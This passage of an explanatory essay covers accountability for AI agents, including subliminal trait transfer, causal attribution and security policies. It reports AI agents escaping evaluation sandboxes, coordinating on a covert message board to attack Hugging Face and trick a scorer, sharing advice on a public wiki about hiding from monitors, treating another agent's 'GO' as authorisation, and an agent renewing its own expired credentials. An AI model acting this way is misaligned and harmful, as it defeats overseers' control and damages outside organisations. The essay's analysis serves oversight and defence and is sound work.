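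Researchers disagreed during 2026 about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to a cheap method of training. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are two thin tables of numbers. The *rank*, r, sets how thin they are, and α scales the correction. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, rank 8 means learning 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The students mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers before training. Afterwards the figure was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when training could change all the weights.

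It also depended on the standing instructions. One group of students was trained at rank 8 with a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". These students mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent under a prompt that called the model Qwen. Nief and colleagues take this as a sign that the channel is fragile. An auditor might find it worrying, because a test under the Qwen prompt could have missed the trait.

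*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026) found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between two different models, OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, the Qwen student chose cats 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent before training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) reports contrary results. It varied the starting weights, the training data and their order, the model size and the architecture, and found that teacher and student don't have to share any of them. The effect didn't require LoRA either. A single positive case can refute a claim of necessity, so these results are stronger evidence on that question than the failures with three animals and two models. They are compatible with the proof by Cloud and colleagues, which shows that shared starting weights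 are sufficient but not that they are necessary.

Other October papers report transfer in more cases. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a newly learned skill, a hidden trigger and a tendency to hack when working as an agent can transfer, but that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences transferred in all eight of its new training tasks, and describes a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming the student's performance. Those students were trained with LoRA, so these results don't help settle whether LoRA is responsible.

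For an overseer, it matters more that the effect exists than how often it occurs. A company that shuts down a faulty model and filters every suspicious word from its output may still pass on part of the fault if it trains a successor on the filtered output. To know which successors to check, the company needs a record of which model produced each piece of training data.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

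In *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988), the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that proving each part of a system secure can fail to deal with all these routes, even if every proof is correct.

In a simplified version of his example, part A receives a secret, 0 or 1, and exchanges a random number of private messages with part B. A then adds the secret to the number of messages and announces whether the total is odd or even. B announces whether the number of messages alone was odd or even.

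| Secret | Number of messages | A announces | B announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even | Even | Even |
| 0 | Odd | Odd | Odd |
| 1 | Even | Odd | Even |
| 1 | Odd | Even | Odd |

If the number of messages is equally likely to be odd or even, nobody can learn anything about the secret from one announcement alone, because A and B each announce "even" half the time whether the secret is 0 or 1. But someone who hears both announcements learns the secret, because the announcements match if it is 0 and differ if it is 1.

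In a test of A alone, the number of messages is unknown, so it could explain either announcement. Once A is connected to B, this is no longer true, because B reveals whether the number was odd or even. McCullough concluded that when parts are connected, each can satisfy an extension of noninterference to systems with unpredictable behaviour while the whole does not. He proposed a stricter property, *restrictiveness*, which the whole has if every part has it. Roughly, a part has this property if its secrets stay hidden no matter what the other parts send it or when.

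Agents rarely come close to meeting either standard, because most have permission to write somewhere that other programs can read. Raftari argues that shell access, a package store, shared credentials and a large allowance for reasoning may each look acceptable when tools are reviewed individually, but together they give an agent a way out. A review would therefore have to examine what an agent can reach by combining its permissions.

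### 1,200 agents and one package service

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each run had its own container, and the company meant to keep most runs apart. But all the runs could use Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages, and many logged in with the same credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, these credentials already allowed agents to leave files for one another, so they didn't have to break into anything to build the first message board.

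The agents later escaped their sandboxes by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
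| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. |
| 4 to 7 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the service. Staff found signs of a break-in and rebuilt it, which also cleared the board, and then restarted the evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents built a new message board and got back onto the internet. |
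| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| 19 July | An alert drew OpenAI's attention to suspicious activity in its own research systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity with the intrusion at Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement. |

On 17 July, between the two disclosures, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

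METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that the agents on the board sent 70,000 messages, or nearly 60 each. These figures cover only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI chose for the investigation, so they leave out the agents that used the earlier board in May and June.

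Through the board, the agents shared information that no single run had. On 10 July, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them there, where agents working on other tasks could get them. The agents also divided the work, with some looking for flaws, others looking for credentials, and others handling communication. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

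The shared memory also spread mistakes. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task within hours of finding each other, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first disclosure that the models wanted the test's solutions. The agents had read the test's published code and believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task properly. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort did not raise their scores.

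Agents also treated one another's messages as permission. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued, although nobody with the right to authorise the attack had done so. The post worked much like a prompt injection, except that it came from another copy of a model the same company was testing.

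Clearing the board on 5 and 6 July didn't restore the separation between runs. The internal model that built the new board had trained during the weeks when the old one existed, and OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced the habit of using improvised channels, so the habit could survive in the model's weights after the messages were gone. Files could also pass access from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

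### A bad sandbox or the wrong unit?

Many security engineers would call this a badly built sandbox. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calling sandboxes "notoriously insecure". Khlaaf points out that an environment connected to a package service isn't sealed off. OpenAI's repairs support this reading, since the company removed the package service from the environment, moved the runs into small virtual machines and initially blocked all their outgoing connections.

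OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't use it to monitor these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

If the package service had had no flaws, the agents probably would not have reached Hugging Face by this path. But they would still have had the message board, and their test scores would still have reflected shared work that OpenAI believed was independent. The boundary around each run was wrong even before the agents broke through it, because it left out a channel they had permission to use. Raftari argues that a collection of separately bounded runs can develop memory and coordination that analyzing any single run would miss.

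Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written from outside OpenAI, supports this second reading. It describes one campaign, run by an autonomous agent system across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". Hugging Face's analysts reconstructed the attack from a single log of more than 17,000 events. They didn't know how OpenAI had divided the work into tasks, so they had no reason to study the runs separately. OpenAI's staff did know, and on 27 June they had to decide whether to stop one evaluation run.

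The responders on 27 June had identified the message board, however, and an internal team had seen it in use a month earlier, so it would be too generous to say that the choice of unit hid the problem. OpenAI says that the board's importance wasn't apparent to the leaders of the response in early July. Part of the problem was the lack of a rule that communication between supposedly separate runs is an incident in itself, however harmless each run appears. The company has since said that it will define such communication as a reason to escalate.

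An earlier episode is harder to blame on a weak sandbox. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site, as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, in which agents shared advice on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Anyone can edit the wiki, so an agent with ordinary web access could post there without breaking in. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. Stronger containers would have helped only if they had kept the agents from posting on public websites.

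The two readings lead to different fixes. A company can make the single run the right unit by giving each run its own copy of the packages and no place to leave anything for other runs. This takes more storage and rules out tasks that need the live web. If runs have to share a service, the company can treat the whole group as the unit and monitor the messages between runs. It then has to collect records from every run in one place and make someone responsible for reading them together.

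Looking only at the group is still a poor way to decide what each agent did. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board didn't join the attack. Some of them said it was unethical and left, and a few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others got in each other's way, and one complained on the board that another agent's programs were blocking its own and kept running despite requests to pause. A report that named only "the swarm" would describe the attack on Hugging Face fairly well, but it would attribute the break-in as much to the agents that refused as to those that carried it out.

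## Who or what caused an outcome when many parts contributed?

An investigator has to work out which actions made a difference to distinguish the agents that broke into Hugging Face from those that refused. Courts and engineers usually start with the *but-for test*, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

In the deleted-table case, the but-for test identifies many causes and gives no basis for ranking them. Suppose the agent copied the command from the web page and would have written nothing like it otherwise. The table would still exist if the page had not contained the command, if the agent had not saved the file, if the repository had rejected it, if the build job had not run it, or if the job's password had not allowed deletions.

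### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test can also miss a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's throw was just as accurate, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore doesn't count as a cause under the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*.

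In cases of *overdetermination*, two causes act together, and either alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. For example, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes. The forest would have burnt down without the match and also without the lightning, so neither passes the test.

Both patterns are easy to produce with software. Two agents can write the same bad line into two files, or a second program can be set up to do whatever the first one fails to do. If an agent broke into a company's server, its owner's lawyers could then argue that another agent would have got in a minute later.

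### Holding the facts fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who also introduced Markov blankets, proposed a definition of *actual cause* that handles these cases. It concerns particular events, such as one fire, and not general tendencies, such as smoking causing cancer. The investigator first lists the variables that matter and writes an equation for how each depends on the others. In Halpern's 2015 version, a candidate is an actual cause if it meets three conditions:

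1. The candidate and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold those variables at the values they actually had and change the candidate, the outcome no longer happens.
3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If the set in the second condition is empty, the condition is just the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant details. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

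For the bottle, the equations need to include whose rock hit it:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. No fact we could hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws. The imagined situation is a little odd, since Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses, but it is meant to isolate how the bottle actually broke.

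In the forest example, the lightning would have started the fire even without the match, whatever else we held fixed. The match and the lightning are a cause only together, and Halpern calls each one *part of a cause*. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself.

Halpern also considers two companies that dump waste in a river and kill the fish. One dumps 100 kilograms and the other 60.

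| Amount needed to kill the fish | Verdict under the 2015 definition |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company is a cause |
| 80 kg | Only the company that dumped 100 kg is a cause |
| 50 kg | Neither is a cause alone, but the two together are |

The case for this definition is that it gives sensible answers in many examples that earlier definitions got wrong. Halpern doesn't claim to have proved that it is the right one, and knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is.

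### Degrees of responsibility

"Part of a cause" is a coarse category. It covers one of two fires and one of eleven voters alike. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a *degree of responsibility*:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor alone. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0.

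If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, one voter's choice becomes decisive only after five of the others have switched sides, making the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter has degree 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0.

These degrees can add up to more than 1. The six voters in the close election have a total of 6, so a court couldn't use the formula to divide damages. The formula is better suited to finding weak points. Chockler and Halpern suggest that designers make sure no component has a high degree of responsibility for a failure, because a component with degree 1 can cause the failure by itself.

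The formula is based on the 2001 version of the definition of cause, which lets an investigator set other variables to values they did not actually have. Under that version, the match and the lightning are both causes, each with degree 1/2.

### Five analyses of the deleted table

In the simplest account of the deleted table, the agent's file contains the command because the page did. The table is deleted if the file contains the command, the job runs the file and the password allows the deletion. The page, the file, the job and the password all have degree 1. This result doesn't identify a single culprit, but it is useful for prevention because the company could have saved the table by changing any one of them.

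Suppose a second agent, working for another team, read the same page and wrote the same command into another file. If the job runs both files at the same moment, each file's degree of responsibility is only 1/2, while the page's remains 1 because both files depend on it. If the job runs the files in turn, the first deletes the table and the second finds nothing to delete. The first file is then in Suzy's position and the second in Billy's, and investigators could tell which ran first only from the job's own log.

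The third possibility is that the model knew the command from its training and would have written it even if the page had not mentioned it. If the investigator's variables are only the page, the file, the job and the password, then removing the command from the page changes nothing, so the page is not a cause. The investigator could add two more variables, one for copying the command from the page and one for the model producing it unaided. The agent did copy the command, so the model did not produce it unaided. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the command from the page, the file no longer contains the command, so the page is a cause.

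| Account of the events | Page | First agent's file | Second agent's file | Build job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, which needed the page | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Two agents, files run at the same moment | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two agents, first agent's file run first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One agent that would have written the command anyway, four variables | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| The same agent and events, six variables | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |

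The last two rows describe the same events. Halpern regards such changes as a merit of the definition, because including a variable for how something came about indicates that we care how it came about. In the forest fire example, adding one variable for "the match burnt the forest without lightning" makes the lightning the only cause, and the match is no longer even part of a cause. An arsonist would therefore have an interest in which variables are chosen.

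Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* allows only the claim that one thing caused another in a particular model of a particular situation. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that judgements of actual causation are subjective in that they depend on the choice of model. But once two investigators have agreed on the variables, they can test the equations, and one of them may turn out to be wrong about whether the agent needed the page.

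None of the five rows required deciding where the agent ends. The variables are events, such as the command being in the file, so two people can agree on them even if one draws the agent's boundary around the run and the other draws it around the deployment. The dispute over the boundary returns if the investigator uses larger variables. With a single variable for "what the deployment did", the investigator can't separate the file's contribution from the job's.

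The list of causes also grows if it includes things that nobody did. The company had no check on the job's commands, nobody had made the table read-only, and no engineer was watching at two in the morning. The table would have survived if any of these had been different. Halpern suggests counting an imagined alternative only if it is at least as normal as what happened. If companies normally check such commands, the missing check is a cause. An engineer watching every build at night would be unusual, so her absence is not a cause. This is sensible, but it makes the answer depend partly on industry custom.

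### Cause, blame and liability

A doctor may cause a patient's death with a drug whose side effects nobody could have known about. Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from *blame*, which depends on what someone believed before acting:

blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × responsibility in it)

In one example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

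Suppose the developer had reviewed the configuration file, noticed the command and approved it, believing there was 1 chance in 50 that anything would run it on a live database. The developer's blame would be 0.02. If the company's documentation stated that a nightly job runs every such file, a developer who had read it would have been nearly certain that the command would run, and their blame would be close to 1. The fair figure depends on whether the developer should have read the documentation. Chockler and Halpern leave that choice open and note that different legal theories have used what a person believed, should have believed, or believed afterwards.

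An investigator can check whether anything in the coding agent's context mentioned the build job, and can rerun the agent with and without that information, as in the earlier test of whether it was aiming at the deletion. Neither check would settle whether blame is the right word for a program. Chockler and Halpern's definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives someone had, which both matter for moral responsibility.

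Legal liability doesn't exactly match either measure. If 80 kilograms would kill the fish, the company that dumped 60 is not a cause under the 2015 definition, but Halpern observes that the law would typically treat it as a contributing cause. A court may also hold an employer liable for an employee's act that the employer knew nothing about.

### Naming the agent and the step

In all these calculations the investigator already knows the equations, but a real investigator starts with a log, which may run to hundreds of steps by several agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could read such logs and find the mistake. They collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, some designed by hand and others generated by an algorithm. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the step of the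 decisive error.

Their definition of a *decisive error* is a but-for test. A step is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. This rule guarantees one answer for each log, but choosing the earliest step is a convention, since later steps may have been just as necessary to the failure.

The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. The annotators themselves were unsure about some of the logs.

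Results improved greatly in 2026. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF as a method that builds graphs of causes from the log and works backwards through them. CHIEF identified the right agent in 77.6 per cent of failures in hand-designed systems and 76.8 per cent in generated ones. It identified the exact step in 29.3 and 52.0 per cent respectively, so in hand-designed systems it still picked the wrong step about seven times in ten.

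Two papers from October report further gains. Jin and colleagues trained their own method, ReCast, on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to recognize likely root causes from a language model's internal state as it reads each step. ReCast's accuracy at identifying the exact step was higher than that of the strongest rival they tested, by 9.19 percentage points in hand-designed systems and 5.65 in generated ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method, which follows how an error spreads from step to step, had the best step accuracy of those it compared, including CHIEF. Every method in that comparison was still much better at naming the agent than the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this is partly because an agent may act many times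 in one log, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Some mistakes are easier to trace than others. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that in one system, attribution was right for 53 per cent of failures by data-processing agents, whose scripts tend to crash visibly, but for only 22 per cent of failures by web agents, whose search results are often ambiguous. Copying a bad command from a page of setup advice is one of the mistakes that are harder to trace.

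A low score doesn't always mean that a method got the failure badly wrong. In *AgentAtlas* (2026), many wrong answers were only one step away from the right one. Some models may have marked the step where the error became visible, while the answer key marked the decision that caused it. People who build these tests also have to decide which failures belong to the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded every run that failed solely because a search service kept timing out, treating these as faults in the environment. This is reasonable for a test of diagnosis, but it builds a boundary between agent and environment into the data before any method is tested. A customer whose order failed because of a timeout might count it as the agent's failure.

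The deleted table would not appear in such a collection, because these datasets are built from runs that failed at their tasks. The coding agent finished its task, reported success and stopped. Someone would have to connect the deletion to that run before anyone could look for the step that caused it.

### Rerunning the afternoon

Even a careful reading of a log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) illustrate this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* with ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. About 85 per cent of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an online service, but about 85 per cent of all the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way. The high share among successful attacks therefore doesn't show that this route is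 more dangerous. After adjusting for other differences, they found no clear effect of the route in either direction.

Their remedy is to stop a run partway, save its state, change only the suspect part of the history, and let the run continue. An experimenter can repair an earlier error, insert one, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or keep the wording and change only its apparent source. They cite one experiment of the last kind, in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared to come from their own reasoning.

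Changing an agent's surroundings can matter as much as changing its history. In ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software, agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when they started from a correct repository and 36.5 per cent when they inherited the results of earlier work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the inherited files accounted for 48 per cent of the later failures. A log of the failing run alone would be misleading about where those failures began.

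*Who&When Pro*, a benchmark from 2026, uses reruns to create 12,326 failures with known causes. For each one, its builders replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run fail. The recorded causes are more reliable than an annotator's opinion, but each failure has only one, so the benchmark can't measure how well a method would do on a case like the table, where five things had to go wrong.

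A rerun is also reliable only if the saved state is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in 24 situations from a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed rule instead of a model to choose actions. They restored several copies from each saved state. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original.

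If a language model runs on another company's servers, exact replay may be impossible, and an investigator then has to compare frequencies. Suppose the company reruns the coding agent 100 times with the original page, and the agent writes the deleting command in 90 runs. With the command removed from the page, the agent writes it in 30 of 100 runs. At most 30 of the 90 runs would have included the command anyway, so at least 60 depended on the page's command. At most 70 did, because the agent leaves the command out in only 70 of the runs without it on the page. If the reruns resemble the original afternoon, the chance that the page made the difference that afternoon is therefore between 60/90 and 70/90, or about 67 to 78 per cent. That range may satisfy a civil court, which usually asks what is more likely than not, but it would not satisfy a criminal one.

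The company would also have to run the build job on a copy of the database each time. Rerunning the agent alone could show only that the page changed the file.

### What the records have to contain

A rerun needs a record to start from. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, an essay about agents that use tools, lists five things an investigator should be able to reconstruct. In the deleted-table case, these five things are spread across several organisations' machines.

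| What to reconstruct | Where the record would be |
|---|---|
| What the user asked | The agent's log |
| What information the agent retrieved | The agent's log, if it keeps the page's text as well as its address |
| Which tool it used | The agent's log |
| Whose permission it used | The repository's records for the file, and the database's for the deletion |
| What changed | The repository's history and the database's records |

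Keeping the page's text matters because its author can edit or remove the page the next day.

The log has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. An agent that works with a developer's permissions can edit any file the developer can edit, including a log in the same folder. The harness can instead send each entry to a separate service that accepts new entries and never alters old ones. To make tampering visible, the service can compute a short fingerprint of every entry together with the fingerprint before it:

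hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

The hash function H turns any text into a short string, or fingerprint, that changes unpredictably if the text changes. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it, so anyone who alters entry 40 changes every fingerprint from the 40th onwards, and an auditor who kept a copy of the latest one will notice. This method exposes altered records but doesn't help with events that nobody recorded.

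The configuration file has to carry a record of its origin. If the harness attached the run's number and the address of the web page to the file, and the build job passed both on with each command, the database's records would link the deletion to the agent's run. The people who maintain the job and the database would have to cooperate, although they have nothing to do with the agent.

Outside a single company, the run also needs a name that other people recognise. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier that others could use to look up information about the system and find out whom to contact after an incident. Such an identifier might have saved days during the attack on Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion before anyone there knew whose model was responsible. But an agent that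 is breaking in has no reason to show its identifier. The agents in that attack were using other people's credentials, so the access records would have pointed to those people.

### From an identifier to an accountable person

Whether anyone can require identifiers and shared logs depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent and can require whatever records it likes. Under *federated governance*, several organisations share an environment and agreed rules, as in an online marketplace, but none can inspect the others' systems at will. In *open environments*, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority.

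Under the framework, the question in each case is who is in a position to act. The company with the deleted table could have tagged its own files and commands that same week, since it controlled the agent, repository, job and database. It could not make the author of a web page sign the page. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address, and refer those gaps to policymakers and standards bodies.

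Even a perfect chain of technical records ends at an account, but a court needs a person or a company to hold responsible. According to *When the Machine Starts to Act*, those who might have to answer for an agent's mistake include the user, the developer, the organisation, the model's provider, whoever connected the tool and whoever failed to read the log. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call the missing link between the account and the responsible party the *legal attribution gap*. They argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the permission had the authority to do so.

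Blycha and colleagues propose a registry in which every AI system and data asset is a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Each registered system would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check those terms as the agent acts. The owner or an authority could withdraw the agent's permission to act. Organisations would deal only with registered agents. They say one of the framework's limits is that some participants will be outside it, and one of the open questions is how to test the design in practice.

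The gap is probably narrower than its name suggests. Blycha and colleagues cite cases in which courts have already attributed the conduct of AI systems to companies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a US court allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. That claim concerns the company's own conduct, so the court may never need to decide which of the 700 agents did what.

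Under *strict liability*, a company that deploys an agent would have to pay for harm the agent causes even if the company had taken all reasonable care. Whether to impose this is unsettled. It would matter less which step caused the harm and more who deployed the agent. This suits the available evidence, because attribution methods are much better at identifying the agent than the exact step. Strict liability would still leave open which deployer pays when agents from three companies contributed.

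### Whose instruction?

Every proposal based on identifiers is open to the objection that an identifier names the sender of a request but doesn't show whose instruction the sender was following. Even if the coding agent had been registered, with its identifier stored beside the configuration file in the repository, the entry would be the same whether the delete command came from the developer, the web page or the model's training.

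Signatures on incoming text would help in some cases. When one of OpenAI's agents took another's "GO" as permission to continue, a signature would have shown that the message came from an agent with no authority to give that order, and a harness could have refused to treat it as an approval. A signature on the setup page would not have helped the developer, because it would have correctly identified the page's author, and the developer was willing to take advice from a stranger's website.

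To find out whose words the agent acted on, an investigator has to rerun it without those words and see what changes. If the agent writes the command in 90 of 100 runs with the page and in 88 of 100 without it, the page's author has a good defence, whatever the file's provenance tag contains. If it writes the command in 90 runs with the page and only 2 without it, the author is very likely a cause of the lost table. The author may still owe the company nothing, because the company let a nightly job with a live password run a file that no one had read.

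## Can a boundary be built and enforced where none is given?

A company can limit what an agent does without first defining where the agent ends. In the deleted-table case, the company could have configured the database to reject deletions from the build job, regardless of what had put the command in the file. Such a limit applies where an action takes effect, so its designer needs to know very little about the model behind the action.

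### A policy at the action boundary

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, published in May 2026, makes the general case for this approach. A security policy consists of constraints on actions and information flows, such as which files an agent may read and who may receive their contents. Someone with the authority to set the policy does so, and nothing the agent reads can loosen it. Software outside the model enforces it at the action boundary. The policy has worked if the software stops a forbidden action, whatever the model was trying to do.

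The argument rests partly on past failures to train models to resist attacks. Researchers tried for years with image classifiers, and other researchers repeatedly broke their defences. The same has happened with language models. The paper therefore makes no assumption about whether the model is reliable, confused or hostile, but it does assume that the trusted computing base works. The model may attack that base, so every interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile use.

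An AI agent can renew its own access even without an attacker directing it. Microsoft saw this in an early test of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. When the agent's short-lived GitHub access token expired, it read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for later use.

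Microsoft responded by moving the code the model writes into a microVM that can't reach the harness's files. Programs in the microVM now receive a placeholder instead of a real credential. A proxy outside the microVM swaps the placeholder for the real credential only if the request matches a single approved call, destination and operation, so a stolen placeholder can't be used anywhere else.

The main limit that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges is that the policy has to change with the task. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions before anyone installs it. In each conversation, an agent gets a new task in ordinary language, and the task may change along the way. A request to tidy up a test database doesn't specify which files the agent may write or which commands those files may contain.

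A second language model could write the policy, but the trusted computing base would then include a component that has no precise specification and that an attacker might mislead. Current results are not good enough to dismiss this concern. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a system whose automatically generated rules covered only about 71 per cent of the necessary constraints.

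People also think about harm at a different level from the one where rules are enforced. An operating system can detect that an agent is writing to a file, but not that another team's program will run one line of that file as a delete command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes translating a request into an enforceable policy, and checking the translation, as an open problem.

### Labels that travel with data

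Permission to read a file places no limit on where its contents may go afterwards. *Information flow control* adds that limit by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying the label along as programs use the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how this works for agents. If a result z comes from x and y, its label is

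label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The *join* of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Before each tool call, a monitor compares the labels with a policy.

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to compare her team's salaries with those at other companies. The assistant reads a salary file that only Ana and Ben may see, and a web page that a stranger wrote. Each text has a two-part label that records whether it is trustworthy and who may read it.

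| Text | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Salary file | Trusted | Ana and Ben |
| Web page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Comparison based on both | Untrusted | Ana and Ben |

Kolluri and colleagues use two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as changing somebody's pay, only if untrusted text did not influence the decision. It may send data only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to send it, or if every recipient is permitted to read the data. After reading the web page, the assistant can therefore send the comparison to Ben, but it can't send it to Carl or change anyone's pay. The simpler rule considered earlier, which bans all messages after an agent has read a salary file, would also have blocked the message to Ben.

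Suppose Ana now asks the same assistant for a two-line description of the web page, to publish on the company's site. If a program simply copied two lines from the page, the copy would have the page's label, which lets anyone read it. But the assistant's context also contains the salary file, and a language model mixes everything in its context, so nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced which words. The only safe assumption is that all of them influenced every word. The description therefore gets the same label as the comparison, and the monitor blocks its publication.

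The labels become more restrictive with each document. If the assistant next reads a file for Ana and Carl only, the permitted readers of everything it writes afterwards are

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Carl} = {Ana}

If the system also read a file that only Ben may see, nobody would be allowed to read its output. Security researchers call this problem *label explosion*. Every output ends up with the restrictions of every input, so the labels no longer distinguish one output from another.

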